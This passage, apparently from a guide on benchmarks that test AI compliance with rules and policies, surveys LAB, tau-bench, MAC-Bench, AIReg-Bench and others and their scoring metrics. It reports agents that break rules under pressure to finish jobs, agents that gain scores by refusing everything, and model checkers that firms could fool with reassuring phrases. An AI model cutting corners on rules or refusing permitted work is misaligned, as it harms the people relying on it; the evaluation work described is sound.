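There is one correct answer to whether the clinic reported in time, but the clinic can satisfy the rulebook in many ways. Suppose it wants a standing policy on data losses. "Report every loss within 72 hours" complies, and so does "report within 120 hours while we have fewer than ten staff". The first is stricter than the rules require, and the second uses all the time that section 9 allows. If a tester chose either one as the only gold answer, a program that looks for a match would mark the other wrong.

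A policy can also look much like a correct one and still be wrong. "Report within 120 hours" suits a clinic with eight staff, but it would lead to late reports once the clinic hired two more people. The tester therefore has to try a proposed policy on several sets of facts.

A solution must also reach its goal. Suppose the clinic loses access to a folder of old waiting-room posters and wants it back. The clinic doesn't have to report this, because the loss is unlikely to harm anyone, so doing nothing would break no rule. But the folder would stay locked, and a tester who checks only for rule violations would still give this plan full marks.

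### Written plans and drafted clauses

Lists of criteria also work for written solutions. For the clinic's response plan, one criterion might check compliance by requiring that the report reach the regulator by Saturday at 09:00, while another might check the plan's goal by requiring that doctors can still find out which patients have allergies. Neither prescribes a method, so quite different plans can pass.

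POLIS-Bench includes a solution task, but the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) from Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, shows in more detail how such criteria work. According to *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), LAB has 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and over 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. LAB tests agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools. Each agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of documents, and has to produce a finished piece of work.

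In one task, a fictional software company is about to be sold for $458 million. The agent has to write a memo that identifies the contract terms a change of owner would trigger, assesses the risks and recommends what to do. The documents contain nine planted legal issues, and the memo has to meet 57 criteria. For example, the memo must state that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive after the sale.

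LAB uses all-or-nothing scoring because, Grupen and colleagues argue, a single missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal closes. Three organisations have published results on private tasks that Harvey held back:

| Run in 2026 | Best model | Tasks solved (%) | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1 | – |
| Artificial Analysis, July | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2 | 93.6 |
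| Vals AI, November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1 | 96.3 |

The May figure comes from *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), and the July figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). The testers used different tools and judges, so the table doesn't measure progress. Claude Fable 5 led in July, but its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, came 37th of 44 in November with 5.0%, which is hard to explain by a difference in legal skill alone.

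The gap between the last two columns arises partly because a model solves a task only if it meets every criterion. If a task had 60 criteria and a model had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all of them only 10% of the time. Gemini 4 Argon solved 27%, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. To solve half the tasks under the same assumption, a model would have to meet 98.9% of the criteria.

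All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies mistakes in the criteria, because a single unsolvable criterion makes the whole task impossible to pass. Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the 120 private tasks for the current version. If each was in a different task, 14% of the tasks had been impossible to pass. Vals AI also found and fixed a fault that hid tracked changes from the judges, which matters when the task is to edit a contract.

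Harvey wrote the tasks and uses LAB to evaluate its own products, so a good score for a Harvey product would need careful checking. The published rankings cover other companies' models, but low scores for these could still help Harvey, which sells specialised legal agents. However, the independent runs also found that most tasks remain unsolved.

LAB has a more basic limitation as a test of compliance, because its criteria cover facts, amounts, recommendations and formatting, and all count equally towards the result. A memo that misstates an amount fails in the same way as one whose advice would put the client in breach. The score therefore measures how often the work is complete, without showing how often following it would break a rule.

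### Rules written as code

A solution can also be a program that checks a company's data against a rule. A tester can run it on cases with known answers, which makes a judge unnecessary. A program for the clinic's rulebook would take the number of staff and the hours until the report, and a tester might try three cases:

- Eight staff, 96 hours: complies.
- Ten staff, 96 hours: violates.
- Eight staff, 121 hours: violates.

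A program that ignores section 9 fails the first case. A program that gives 120 hours to clinics with *up to* ten staff fails only the second, so a tester who left out that case would miss the error.

*Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 361 short rules for companies on the Beijing Stock Exchange. Experts split the rules into 1,159 units, each with a subject, a condition, a constraint and any context, and marked 864 links between units. They also wrote 307 programming tasks. A model passes a task if its code runs and gives the right result on every test.

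The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed on the first attempt, depending on what it received. The example is a solved task that shows the model what is wanted.

| Input to the model | All 307 tasks (%) | One or two missing lines, 215 tasks (%) | Three missing lines, 34 tasks (%) | Whole program, 58 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule, one example | 52.9 | 68.0 | 41.5 | 0.7 |
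| Experts' units, no example | 53.5 | 68.6 | 46.5 | 0.0 |
| Experts' units, one example | 60.6 | 69.4 | 47.4 | 35.1 |
| Experts' units and reasoning steps, one example | 78.1 | 85.4 | 64.4 | 59.4 |

The overall score of 52.9% is a poor measure of whether the model can turn a rule into a program, because in 70% of the tasks it only had to fill in one or two lines, and the surrounding code already contained most of the interpretation. When it had to write the whole program from the original rule, it almost always failed.

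Some of those failures may be due to format. The tests expect output columns named after the experts' unit numbers, and even with the experts' units, the model wrote no correct program until it saw an example. In the last row, the model also had a lot of help, because the reasoning steps explain how to get from the rule to the code. A user can't count on having such units for a new rule. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the models that tried to split the rules themselves, identified only 49% of the units correctly.

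The errors that Li and colleagues print are more informative than the scores. One rule covers bonus shares, which a company gives its shareholders for free, spreading its profit over more shares. A company may not announce a large bonus issue if its earnings per share would then be below 0.2 yuan. Another article defines "large" as at least five new shares for every ten. If a company earns 0.28 yuan per share and issues five for ten, its earnings per share would fall to 0.28 × 10/15, or 0.19 yuan, so the rule forbids the plan.

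The code from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, compared the original 0.28 with the limit and would have allowed it. It also inferred bonus issues from growth in the company's total capital, which can have other causes, although the data listed bonus shares directly. After detecting such growth, it treated every later period as affected. The code is valid Python, and a reader who didn't know the rule could easily miss the mistakes.

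Li and colleagues chose rules that a program can check and left out extremely ambiguous ones, so their test gives little evidence of how well models handle terms such as "reasonable". They tested models from early 2025. Current models generally write far better code, but they may still pick the wrong definition from another article.

Running a program and checking its answer can also miss errors, because two errors can cancel out. Xiao and Cai (2026) examined nine benchmarks in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* and found an example in DeonticBench, which supplies reference programs for tax cases. A taxpayer, Alice, should get $2,000 for herself and $2,000 for her father. The program counts the father twice and leaves Alice out, so it still arrives at $4,000. It would give the wrong total for a taxpayer with no dependants. The best protection is to test the program on several cases that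 vary one fact at a time.

A benchmark's reference program can also produce wrong gold answers. In the tax part of RuleArena, Xiao and Cai found that the program did not apply the form's instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative result. Correcting that one step changed 27 of 300 gold answers. In one case, the gold answer was a $387 refund, so a model that followed the form and answered that $703 was due would have been marked wrong.

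### Agents bound by a policy

Agents can also carry out a solution, for example by changing a booking in a database. The best-known test of this is τ-bench (tau-bench), released in 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The agent works for an airline or a shop and serves a customer played by another language model. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. In one task, the customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. The agent has to refuse the change and suggest cancelling the flight and booking a new one.

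When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the makers marked as correct. The agent can ask its questions in any order and word its replies freely, as long as the database ends up in that state.

τ-bench also measures reliability, because a company needs an agent that follows the policy every time. If an agent solves a task with probability p, it succeeds in all of k independent attempts with probability pᵏ. The metric, written pass^k, is the average of this over all tasks. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Had every task been equally hard for it, the figure would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. GPT-4o therefore handled some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

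In the original tasks, the agent controlled everything. Sierra's *𝜏²-bench* (2025) added technical support for phone customers, who have to carry out some of the steps themselves. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom* has since reached 99.1%, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated.

τ³-bench, which Barres and colleagues released in March 2026, is much harder. In its banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant policy among 698 documents and then act on it. According to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks, and 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Most failures therefore had causes other than search. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* has since risen to 51.3%, by Qwen3.8 Max. Even the best agent still gets about half of these tasks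 wrong, although a failure may mean an unfinished job and not a broken rule.

### What the final state can hide

Suppose a company's policy requires the agent to check a caller's identity before changing an address. An agent that changes the address first and checks afterwards leaves the database in the same state as one that follows the policy. A tester has to inspect the agent's steps to tell the two apart.

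*Governance at the Boundary* (2026) describes a way to test whether a bank's agent follows the rules. The system logs every action, and a program replays the actions in order on a fresh copy of the database. The program can then check each rule against the facts at the time of the action. Some rules require one action before another, some allow only listed actions, and others forbid an action under a certain condition. Checking the ten rules in the set requires no LLM judge. A replay would also catch an agent that lifted a freeze on an account and then reimposed it, which a check of the final state would miss.

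Step-by-step checks help only if they match the policy. In WorkArena++, a test of office agents, Xiao and Cai found a scheduling task that allows at most one hour between requests. Its checking program used a limit of 24 hours and accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. A task in another benchmark, TheAgentCompany, requires an agent to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. Replies with the right cost got full credit even when Xiao and Cai reversed the statement about the budget. Before using a checker, a tester should check that it rejects solutions that each contain one deliberate breach.

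MAC-Bench checks an agent's steps on a much larger scale. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Goodhart's Law*) used a language model to turn laws and security standards, including the GDPR and the AI Act, into 847 "atomic" rules that a program or a judge can check one at a time. Other agents used these rules to build 4,128 scenarios with simulated databases and file systems. The agents under test had to complete a job while someone in the scenario pressed them to cut corners.

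Without pressure, the six models with published baselines complied with 94% to 99% of the rules, weighted by severity. Under strong pressure, GPT-5 still completed 98.2% of the jobs, but its compliance rate fell from 99.1% to 35.2%. Claude 3 had the highest compliance rate of the 12 models under this pressure, at 52.1%, and completed 91.4% of the jobs. A tester who measured only completed jobs would have ranked GPT-5 first and missed its low compliance. These models are now old, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones.

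How the agents are organised can matter as much as the model. When GPT-4o worked as a single agent under the same pressure, it completed 88.5% of the jobs and had a compliance rate of 72.1%. In a hierarchy of agents that divided the work, it completed 96.8% but its compliance rate was only 38.5%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent handles its own part and none tracks the whole policy. A buyer should test the complete system rather than rely on a score for the underlying model.

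### When a task conflicts with its own policy

An agent can also fail because it follows the policy and the gold answer doesn't. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page states that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. Some task descriptions are ambiguous. Some gold answers contain the wrong passenger details, and others contradict the policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy forbids the agent to cancel. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26 tasks, so each task now counts for almost four percentage points of the score.

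*SABER* (2025) reports similar problems and corrects the tasks instead of removing them. In one type of shop task, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has several on file. An agent that picks a different card from the gold answer has not broken any rule. τ³-bench includes a broad set of corrections to the earlier tasks, many of them from outside audits.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), an audit by IBM researchers, used two LLM judges to count "policy violations" in the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench. One judge found 19 (0.38 per task) and the other found 30 (0.60 per task). These violations are customer requests that the policy forbids, such as removing a passenger from a booking. A test needs such requests to show whether the agent refuses them, so they are not faults in the benchmark. By this measure τ³-bench is rather easy, because the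 best machine-written sets had 1.5 to 2.3 violations per task. Only 31% to 46% of the policy's items had three or more tasks with a request that violates them.

Koren and colleagues also had the judges rate, from 1 to 10, how well the expected behaviour in each task complies with the policy. The averages were only 5.3 and 3.8. However, the judges deducted points for missing steps, and τ³-bench usually states just the outcome, such as whether the agent approves a cancellation, so an expected behaviour that is correct but brief gets a low rating. The audit therefore doesn't show how many expected behaviours break the policy. Someone would have to check each one against the policy to find out.

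### Scoring the goal and compliance

A tester who measures both success and compliance has to decide whether to combine them. Zhao and colleagues multiply the success rate (SR) by a factor that falls as violations increase:

CSR = SR × (1 − α × (1 − CR))

CR is the compliance rate, and α sets how much violations count. With α at 1, the formula is SR × CR, which gives GPT-5 0.982 × 0.352, or 34.6%. The single GPT-4o agent would get 63.8% and the hierarchy 37.3%, so the single agent scores much higher despite completing fewer jobs.

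The product penalises an agent that neglects either aim, but it doesn't show how often one run achieves both. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 jobs, and a run counts as compliant if it breaks no rule:

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, breaks no rule | 50 | 0 |
| Reaches the goal, breaks a rule | 0 | 50 |
| Misses the goal, breaks no rule | 0 | 50 |
| Misses the goal, breaks a rule | 50 | 0 |
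| SR × CR | 25% | 25% |

Agents A and B get the same score, even though A does half of its jobs properly and B does none properly. Publishing the four counts is better. If a ranking needs a single number, the share of runs that reach the goal without breaking a rule is easy to understand.

The four counts also show which group of runs to examine for causes. Zhao and colleagues call the gap between success and compliance "Machiavellian", but an agent that overlooks a rule produces the same gap as one that breaks it knowingly. Someone has to read the logs of the runs that reached the goal but broke a rule to tell which happened.

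### Refusals and over-cautious plans

An agent that refuses everything commits no violation, as Rhodes and Singer (2026) point out in *BMMS*, a set of metrics that can be applied to any published policy. Their compliance score excludes the questions a model declines, so a model could raise its score by refusing those it would get wrong. They therefore propose a separate measure of over-refusal. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring how well a model obeys when it acts, but the refusal rate then has to be reported with the score.

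In a test with a goal, whether a refusal is correct depends on the task. If the policy forbids what the customer wants and no permitted alternative exists, the agent should decline and leave the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing would also pass this check. The mix of tasks therefore matters a great deal, because an agent can score well by refusing everything if most requests are forbidden, or by doing whatever the customer wants if hardly any are.

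A good remedy is to pair similar tasks that require different actions. *Governance at the Boundary* includes an ordinary account opening, which the agent must not refer to a superior, and a possible match with a sanctions list, where it must freeze the account and refer the case. An agent that always refers cases, or never does, will fail one of the two tasks. For the clinic, a tester could pair the locked patient records with the locked posters and see whether the model recommends a report in both cases.

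An overly cautious solution shouldn't always fail. The policy of reporting every loss within 72 hours creates some unnecessary work for the clinic, but many managers would choose it because it is simple and stays valid as the clinic grows. A plan to close the clinic until the regulator replies also complies, but patients would go untreated. The tester has to rule out unacceptable drawbacks in the goal beforehand, for instance by requiring that appointments continue, or the judge will have to decide how much caution is too much.

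### One serious breach in a good solution

Suppose a plan restores the clinic's records by Tuesday and keeps appointments running, but sends the report on Sunday, a day late. It meets nine of ten criteria, so with equal weights it scores 90%, even though it breaks the rule the clinic most needed to follow.

Even if strict obligations get more weight, a model can break one and still score about as high as a model that breaks only softer ones. Rhodes and Singer give an obligation a weight of 5 if the source text words it as strict and 1.5 if it is softer. Under a policy with one strict obligation and nine softer ones, a model that breaks only the strict one scores 73%, and a model that breaks three softer ones scores 76%. Rhodes and Singer found that their ranking of models stayed the same when they varied the ratio of the weights from one to seven. But a buyer who wants to know whether a system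 is safe to use needs more than its rank, and can't tell from an average of 73% that the system broke the only strict obligation.

Alternatively, a serious breach can cancel all other credit. In the current version of its LAB test, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. This reflects how a client would treat advice that rests on an invented fact. However, one false alarm from a judge can then leave a good solution with no credit, so a person should confirm each breach that has this effect.

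The test's makers should therefore write a short list of disqualifying breaches before they see any answers. For the clinic, a late report would be on the list, while an on-time report that lacks a phone number would only lose a point. They should also publish the number of disqualifying breaches separately from the average score. If two systems both average 90%, a clinic would have good reason to prefer the one that never reports late.

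## Testing whether a model can judge compliance

Compliance judgments are easy to mark once someone has labelled the cases. The tester first has to make difficult choices about which verdicts the model may give, where the cases come from, who sets the gold answers and which metric to report. A poor choice on any of these can make a useless system look good.

### Which verdicts to allow

The simplest test allows only "complies" and "violates". That works for the clinic with eight staff, but small changes to the facts produce cases that fit neither answer:

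| Case under the invented rulebook | Suitable verdict |
|---|---|
| Eight staff, report after 96 hours | Complies |
| Twelve staff, report after 96 hours | Violates |
| Number of staff unknown, report after 96 hours | Missing information |
| Eleven people in nine full-time jobs, report after 96 hours | Needs review |
| Clinic without a licence, report after 96 hours | Not applicable |

A model that may only answer yes or no has to guess when the number of staff is unknown.

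A scale, for instance from 1 (compliance is very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), lets the model express doubt. Other tests also require the model to identify the rule. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025), the model sees a piece of code from a real app and has to list every article of a privacy law that the code may breach. In *CompliBench* (2026), a test on customer-service conversations, the model has to say for each of the agent's turns which guideline applies and whether the agent broke it. A conversation counts as correct only if the model judges every turn correctly.

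### Where the cases and labels come from

Invented cases are easy to produce, and the tester can decide how many of them contain a violation. Real documents are harder to get and label, but they contain the vague and promotional language that companies actually use. *Judging by the Rules* (Xu, Arodi and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences from 5,731 statements in which Australian companies report on modern slavery in their supply chains. A small model trained for the task achieved the best overall F1, 0.639, ahead of GPT-4o.

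The labels can also come from a regulator's past decisions, as in *Code-as-Auditor* (2026). These decisions have more authority than an annotator's opinion. But regulators mostly investigate when something seems to have gone wrong, so a dataset of their decisions probably has few ordinary compliant cases.

When experts disagree about how to label a case, the tester has to decide what to do with it. For *FinGuard* (2026), a test on financial questions and answers, three experts initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 items on which they still disagreed, leaving 1,020. A careful system should refer cases like the discarded ones to a person.

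### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold answer. If 70 of a test's 100 cases comply with a rule and 30 violate it, a system that always answers "complies" is 70% accurate but catches no violations.

Precision and recall show the problem, with violations in place of clauses. Recall is the share of violations that the system catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real violations. F1 combines them:

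F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

The table compares the constant answer with two imaginary checkers:

| System | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "complies" | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Checker A | 24 | 6 | 16 | 78% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Checker B | 27 | 3 | 30 | 67% | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

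Checker B is less accurate than a system that does nothing, although it catches 27 of the 30 violations.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) sets the task of checking confidentiality agreements against a company's own guidelines. Applying 95 guidelines to five contracts gives 475 decisions, and the company's lawyers verified the gold answers. The paper's text puts the compliant share at roughly 70%, but its results imply 86.5%, or 411 decisions, which leaves only 64 violations.

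| Method | Accuracy, all contracts (%) | Violation F1, all contracts (%) | Accuracy, contract with 5 violations (%) | Violation F1, same contract (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "complies" | 86.5 | 0 | 94.7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 75.8 | 42.2 | 80.4 | 26.8 |
| PolicyGuard with GPT-4.1 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 94.4 | 55.3 |

With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 flagged so many compliant clauses that it was over ten points less accurate than a system that approves everything. PolicyGuard did much better. It turns each guideline into a logical rule, asks the model narrow true/false questions about the contract, and uses a program to work out the verdict. Even so, on the contract with only five violations, PolicyGuard was slightly less accurate than approving everything.

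PolicyGuard was also more consistent. Over ten runs, the simple prompt averaged 76.1% accuracy but got only 69.1% of decisions right every time. PolicyGuard averaged 93.4% and got 92.1% right every time. A newer model narrowed the gap in accuracy. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork tool reached 85.0% accuracy and an F1 of 65.4%, while PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 87.1% and 70.8%. Malik and his co-authors work for Fujitsu and were testing their own system, so an outside test would be useful.

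### F1 depends on the mix of cases

F1 is better than accuracy here, but it also changes with the base rate, the share of cases that contain a violation. Suppose a checker catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant cases. In 1,000 cases with 300 violations, it raises 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, for an F1 of 0.84. In 1,000 cases with 20 violations, the same checker raises 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, and its F1 drops to 0.26. Violations are much more common in many benchmarks than in a company's normal work, so a buyer should recalculate precision with a realistic base rate.

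Even a system that always gives the same answer can get a high F1. In FinGuard, 72.9% of the users' questions are unsafe but only 30.9% of the responses are, so a system that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.84 on the questions and 0.47 on the responses.

The tester also has to state which verdict counts as positive. Xu and colleagues count a sentence as positive if it meets the legal criterion, so a false positive is a missed violation. In a test that looks for violations, a false positive is a compliant case wrongly flagged as a violation. To avoid confusion, the tester can report F1 for both verdicts, as Hu and colleagues do for permitted and prohibited cases in OmniCompliance-100K.

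### Measuring agreement on a scale

On a 1-to-5 scale, answering 4 when the experts chose 5 is a smaller mistake than answering 1. Quadratically weighted kappa takes this into account by squaring the difference between the scores:

κ = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared difference between the model's score and the experts' score for the same case. E is the average squared difference across every pairing of a model score with an expert score, whichever cases they belong to, and represents the difference expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

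Suppose the experts score four cases 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 2, 2, 4 and 5. The scores differ only on the first case, by one point, so D is 1/4, or 0.25. Across the 16 possible pairings of an expert score with a model score, the squared difference averages 4.25. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.25/4.25, or 0.94.

Bias is the average of the model's score minus the experts' score. A positive bias means that the model is too lenient. The table adds two more models on the same four cases:

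| Model | Scores | Exact matches | Bias | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small error | 2, 2, 4, 5 | 3 of 4 | +0.25 | 0.94 |
| One large error | 5, 2, 4, 5 | 3 of 4 | +1.00 | 0.20 |
| Slightly lenient throughout | 2, 3, 5, 5 | 1 of 4 | +0.75 | 0.84 |

The lenient model has a high kappa although it matches the experts only once. Its errors are consistent, so a tester could correct many of them by moving the cut-off for a violation. Moving the cut-off would not help with the model that made one large error, which passed a case that the experts considered a clear violation.

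Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several annotators, even when different people score different cases. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The observed disagreement comes from comparing annotators who scored the same case.

Both statistics can be close to zero even when people or models usually agree. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), experts and an LLM judge rated 37 requirements that a tool had written for two AI systems. On correctness and completeness, the judge and the majority of experts passed all 37, so a judge that always gave high ratings would have agreed with the experts just as often. On clarity, the judge agreed with the majority on 31 requirements, but would have agreed on 35 if it had always given high ratings. Alpha did not differ reliably from zero because, with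 hardly any low ratings, chance alone produces nearly as much agreement.

Some papers report how often a model comes within one point of the experts. This measure is very lenient, because on a five-point scale a model's answer of 3 counts as a match whether the experts chose 2, 3 or 4. Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) present *PASTA*, a tool that checks descriptions of AI systems against several laws. They report that 87% to 94% of scores were within one point of the experts' labels, but the rank correlation for violations was only 0.63.

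### AIReg-Bench

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess whether their systems comply before selling them. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that this can take two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. The benchmark tests whether a model can do part of this work, judging from an excerpt of technical documentation whether a system complies with one article of the Act.

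Hardly any real documentation is public, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts in three steps:

1. The model described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch.
2. For each system it got one of five articles, on risk management (Article 9), data (10), record-keeping (12), human oversight (14) or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15). It then wrote a profile that specified whether and how the system would breach the article.
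3. It wrote the documentation to fit the profile, without commenting on whether the system complied.

A third of the excerpts were meant to comply, and the rest were meant to contain a violation. The prompt specified subtle and realistic violations because shorter prompts had produced very obvious ones.

Six law students, law graduates and lawyers then labelled the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). Their median rating for plausibility was 4 out of 5. The gold answer is the median of the three compliance scores, regardless of whether the excerpt was meant to comply. This was sensible because at least 34 scores of 4 or 5 went to excerpts with a planted violation. There were 154 such scores among the 360, and the excerpts meant to comply could account for only 120 of them.

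Agreement among the annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one of whom scored 0.917 points too low on average and the other 0.600 too high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. The annotators disagreed most about risk management in a credit-scoring system, which they scored 1, 5 and 5. The gold answer is 5, so a model that gives the dissenting expert's score of 1 is off by four points, the maximum.

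Ten models received the excerpt, the system description, the article and nearly the same instructions as the annotators. In the table, "above" and "below" show how often each model's score was higher or lower than the median.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Bias | Exact (%) | Above (%) | Below (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 0.911 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 25.8 | 0.903 |
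| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 10.8 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 52.5 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 0.846 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0.845 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 53.3 | 42.5 | 4.2 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 41.7 | 22.5 | 35.8 | 0.913 |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 38.3 | 20.8 | 40.8 | 0.903 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 40.0 | 39.2 | 20.8 | 0.796 |
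| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 1.7 | 0.736 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. o3 mini's result is the most worrying. It was more lenient than the experts in 54.2% of cases and stricter in only 1.7%, so a company that relied on it would tend to overlook problems. A model with almost no bias can still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5's bias was almost zero, but it missed the exact score in 42.5% of cases.

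The choice of metric changes the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash is seventh on kappa but has the best F1, which depends only on whether a score falls in the range 1–3 or 4–5. This F1 treats compliance as the positive class, so it doesn't measure how well the models catch violations.

Instructing GPT-4o to be critical and harsh reduced its bias from +0.458 to +0.125, but also lowered its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722. Without the text of the articles, its kappa was still 0.654, so a respectable score doesn't show that a model relies on the rule it receives. Sadhu and colleagues test directly whether it does.

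All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models may well agree more closely with the median, but gains near the top would mean little when the experts disagree this much.

### Comparing the models with the experts

The kappa of 0.863 measures Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the median of three experts' scores, while the alpha of 0.651 measures the experts' agreement with each other. The two numbers therefore don't show that the model judges compliance better than the experts. Taking the median removes much of the individual variation. If three experts give scores of 2, 4 and 5, they differ by up to three points, but a model that answers 4 matches the median exactly. The two annotators with strong biases also lower alpha much more than they affect the medians. The comparison of judges with attorneys in Legal Research Bench had the same problem.

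A fairer comparison leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees more closely with the others. Marino and colleagues did this for 60 excerpts and three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three people, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. This is much better evidence that Gemini performed about as well as the annotators. However, the annotators had general legal training rather than expertise in the AI Act, because Marino and colleagues found very few willing experts.

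### What a planted violation can test

Planting violations gives the tester control but also determines what kinds of violation appear. The AIReg-Bench prompt forbade lies and missing details, so the evidence for each violation is supposed to be in the text. A real company has an incentive to describe its system favourably, and the problem may be in what it leaves out. A model could do well on AIReg-Bench and still fail to notice that a company had skipped a test. Each excerpt also covers one known article, so the model doesn't have to work out which rules apply.

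A language model may also leave clues to the verdict in the cases it writes. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *COMPACT*, cite earlier work on privacy rules in which models scored 92.6% on synthetic cases and 80.3% on real court cases. They attribute the gap to features such as wording that hints at the verdict. A tester who uses planted violations should therefore include at least a small set of real cases and report the results on them separately.

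### Broad principles

Some rules set a standard of conduct without listing specific steps. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires advertising for investments to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and an advertisement can contain every required warning and still mislead. The regulator's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

*A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) introduces Principle-Bench, which tests models on these two principles using 168 scenarios about crypto-asset promotions. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote the scenarios from summaries of the regulator's material. Each prompt specified the verdict the scenario should deserve, and that verdict became the gold answer, which no independent expert checked.

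The same model then judged the scenarios. On the original versions, it was 96% accurate on the advertising rule and 74% on the Consumer Duty. These figures exclude the 7% to 16% of scenarios for which its output was in the wrong format. Three methods based on embeddings were only 50% accurate but got an F1 of 0.67, the same as always answering positive on an evenly split set.

Twenty-eight scenarios added reassuring statements to promotions that were meant to violate a principle. Accuracy on the Consumer Duty dropped from 74% to 27%, while on the advertising rule it stayed at 92%. Sarkar concludes that a firm could deceive the model by adding the right phrases. This is a real risk, since a company that knows how a checker works can write its documents to pass it.

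However, the requested verdicts make the size of the drop hard to interpret. One of the added statements is "Client can absorb a total loss". If that is true, it affects how likely the customer is to come to harm, so a reasonable judge might change the verdict. Sarkar argues that the fault is in the model because a second model, from a different family, often disagreed with it on these scenarios (kappa 0.16). But two models may also disagree because the cases are unclear, and their kappa on the original Consumer Duty scenarios was only 0.49. Financial lawyers would have to label the altered scenarios to settle this. There are also so few scenarios that a single verdict moves the score by about seven points.

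AIReg-Bench shows how to avoid the problem. Its makers also requested particular violations, but then used the experts' scores as the gold answers.

### Clauses that interact

Judging whether the clinic complied requires reading three clauses together. Singh and colleagues built the ACE benchmark for such cases. It has 4,700 scenarios based on 633 real contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI. To create the scenarios, GPT-4o extracted from each clause who must, may or must not do what, and by when. It then linked clauses that define a term, create an exception or depend on one another, and wrote scenarios about difficult combinations.

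The scenarios are meant to mislead a careless reader. In the clinic's terms, they are of three types:

- **Compliant, with a distraction.** A clinic with eight staff reports after 96 hours in a hurried email that apologises for the delay.
- **A violation, with an excuse.** A clinic with ten staff reports after 96 hours because it was waiting in good faith for its IT supplier.
- **Not applicable.** The scenario is about data loss, but the model gets clauses from the same rulebook about advertising.

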